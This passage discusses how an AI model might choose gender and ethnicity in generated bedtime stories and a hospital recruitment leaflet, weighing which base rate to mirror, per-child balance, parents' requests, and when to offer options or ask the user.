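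People who favour mirroring disagree about which base rate the bedtime story should mirror. If the standard is how people complete stories about animals, only about a quarter of the animals with a gender would be female. If the standard is the population of residents, about half the heroes would be girls, which a developer aiming for equality might also choose. Agreeing to use residents would therefore resolve much of the dispute over the heroes' sex, but not over their ethnicity, religion or family structure, where an equal split would give small groups far more heroes than their share of residents.

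An overall target can also fail individual children. A developer could reach 50% by giving half of its young users only girls as heroes and the other half only boys. If the aim is to widen children's expectations, each child has to hear stories about both. A parent's request should normally override this mix, for instance if a parent asks for only girl heroes because their daughter wants every hero to be like her.

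The nurse example causes the sharpest disagreement because the leaflet shows one person, and a single picture can't match a percentage. Most nurses in the United States are women, so mirroring would usually produce a woman and occasionally a man. A hospital trying to recruit more men has a good reason to ask for a man every time. Zheng and colleagues' list allows for this, since the relevant population can be the intended audience when material is aimed at particular readers.

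Applicants also learn about a real workplace from a leaflet. If the picture shows a varied team that the hospital doesn't have, it misleads them, which a story about an invented hospital wouldn't do. The model can't infer the hospital's staff or recruitment plans from the word "nurse". It would make sense to offer several pictures or ask whom the leaflet should attract, since an employer designing a leaflet has more reason to answer than a parent requesting a bedtime story.
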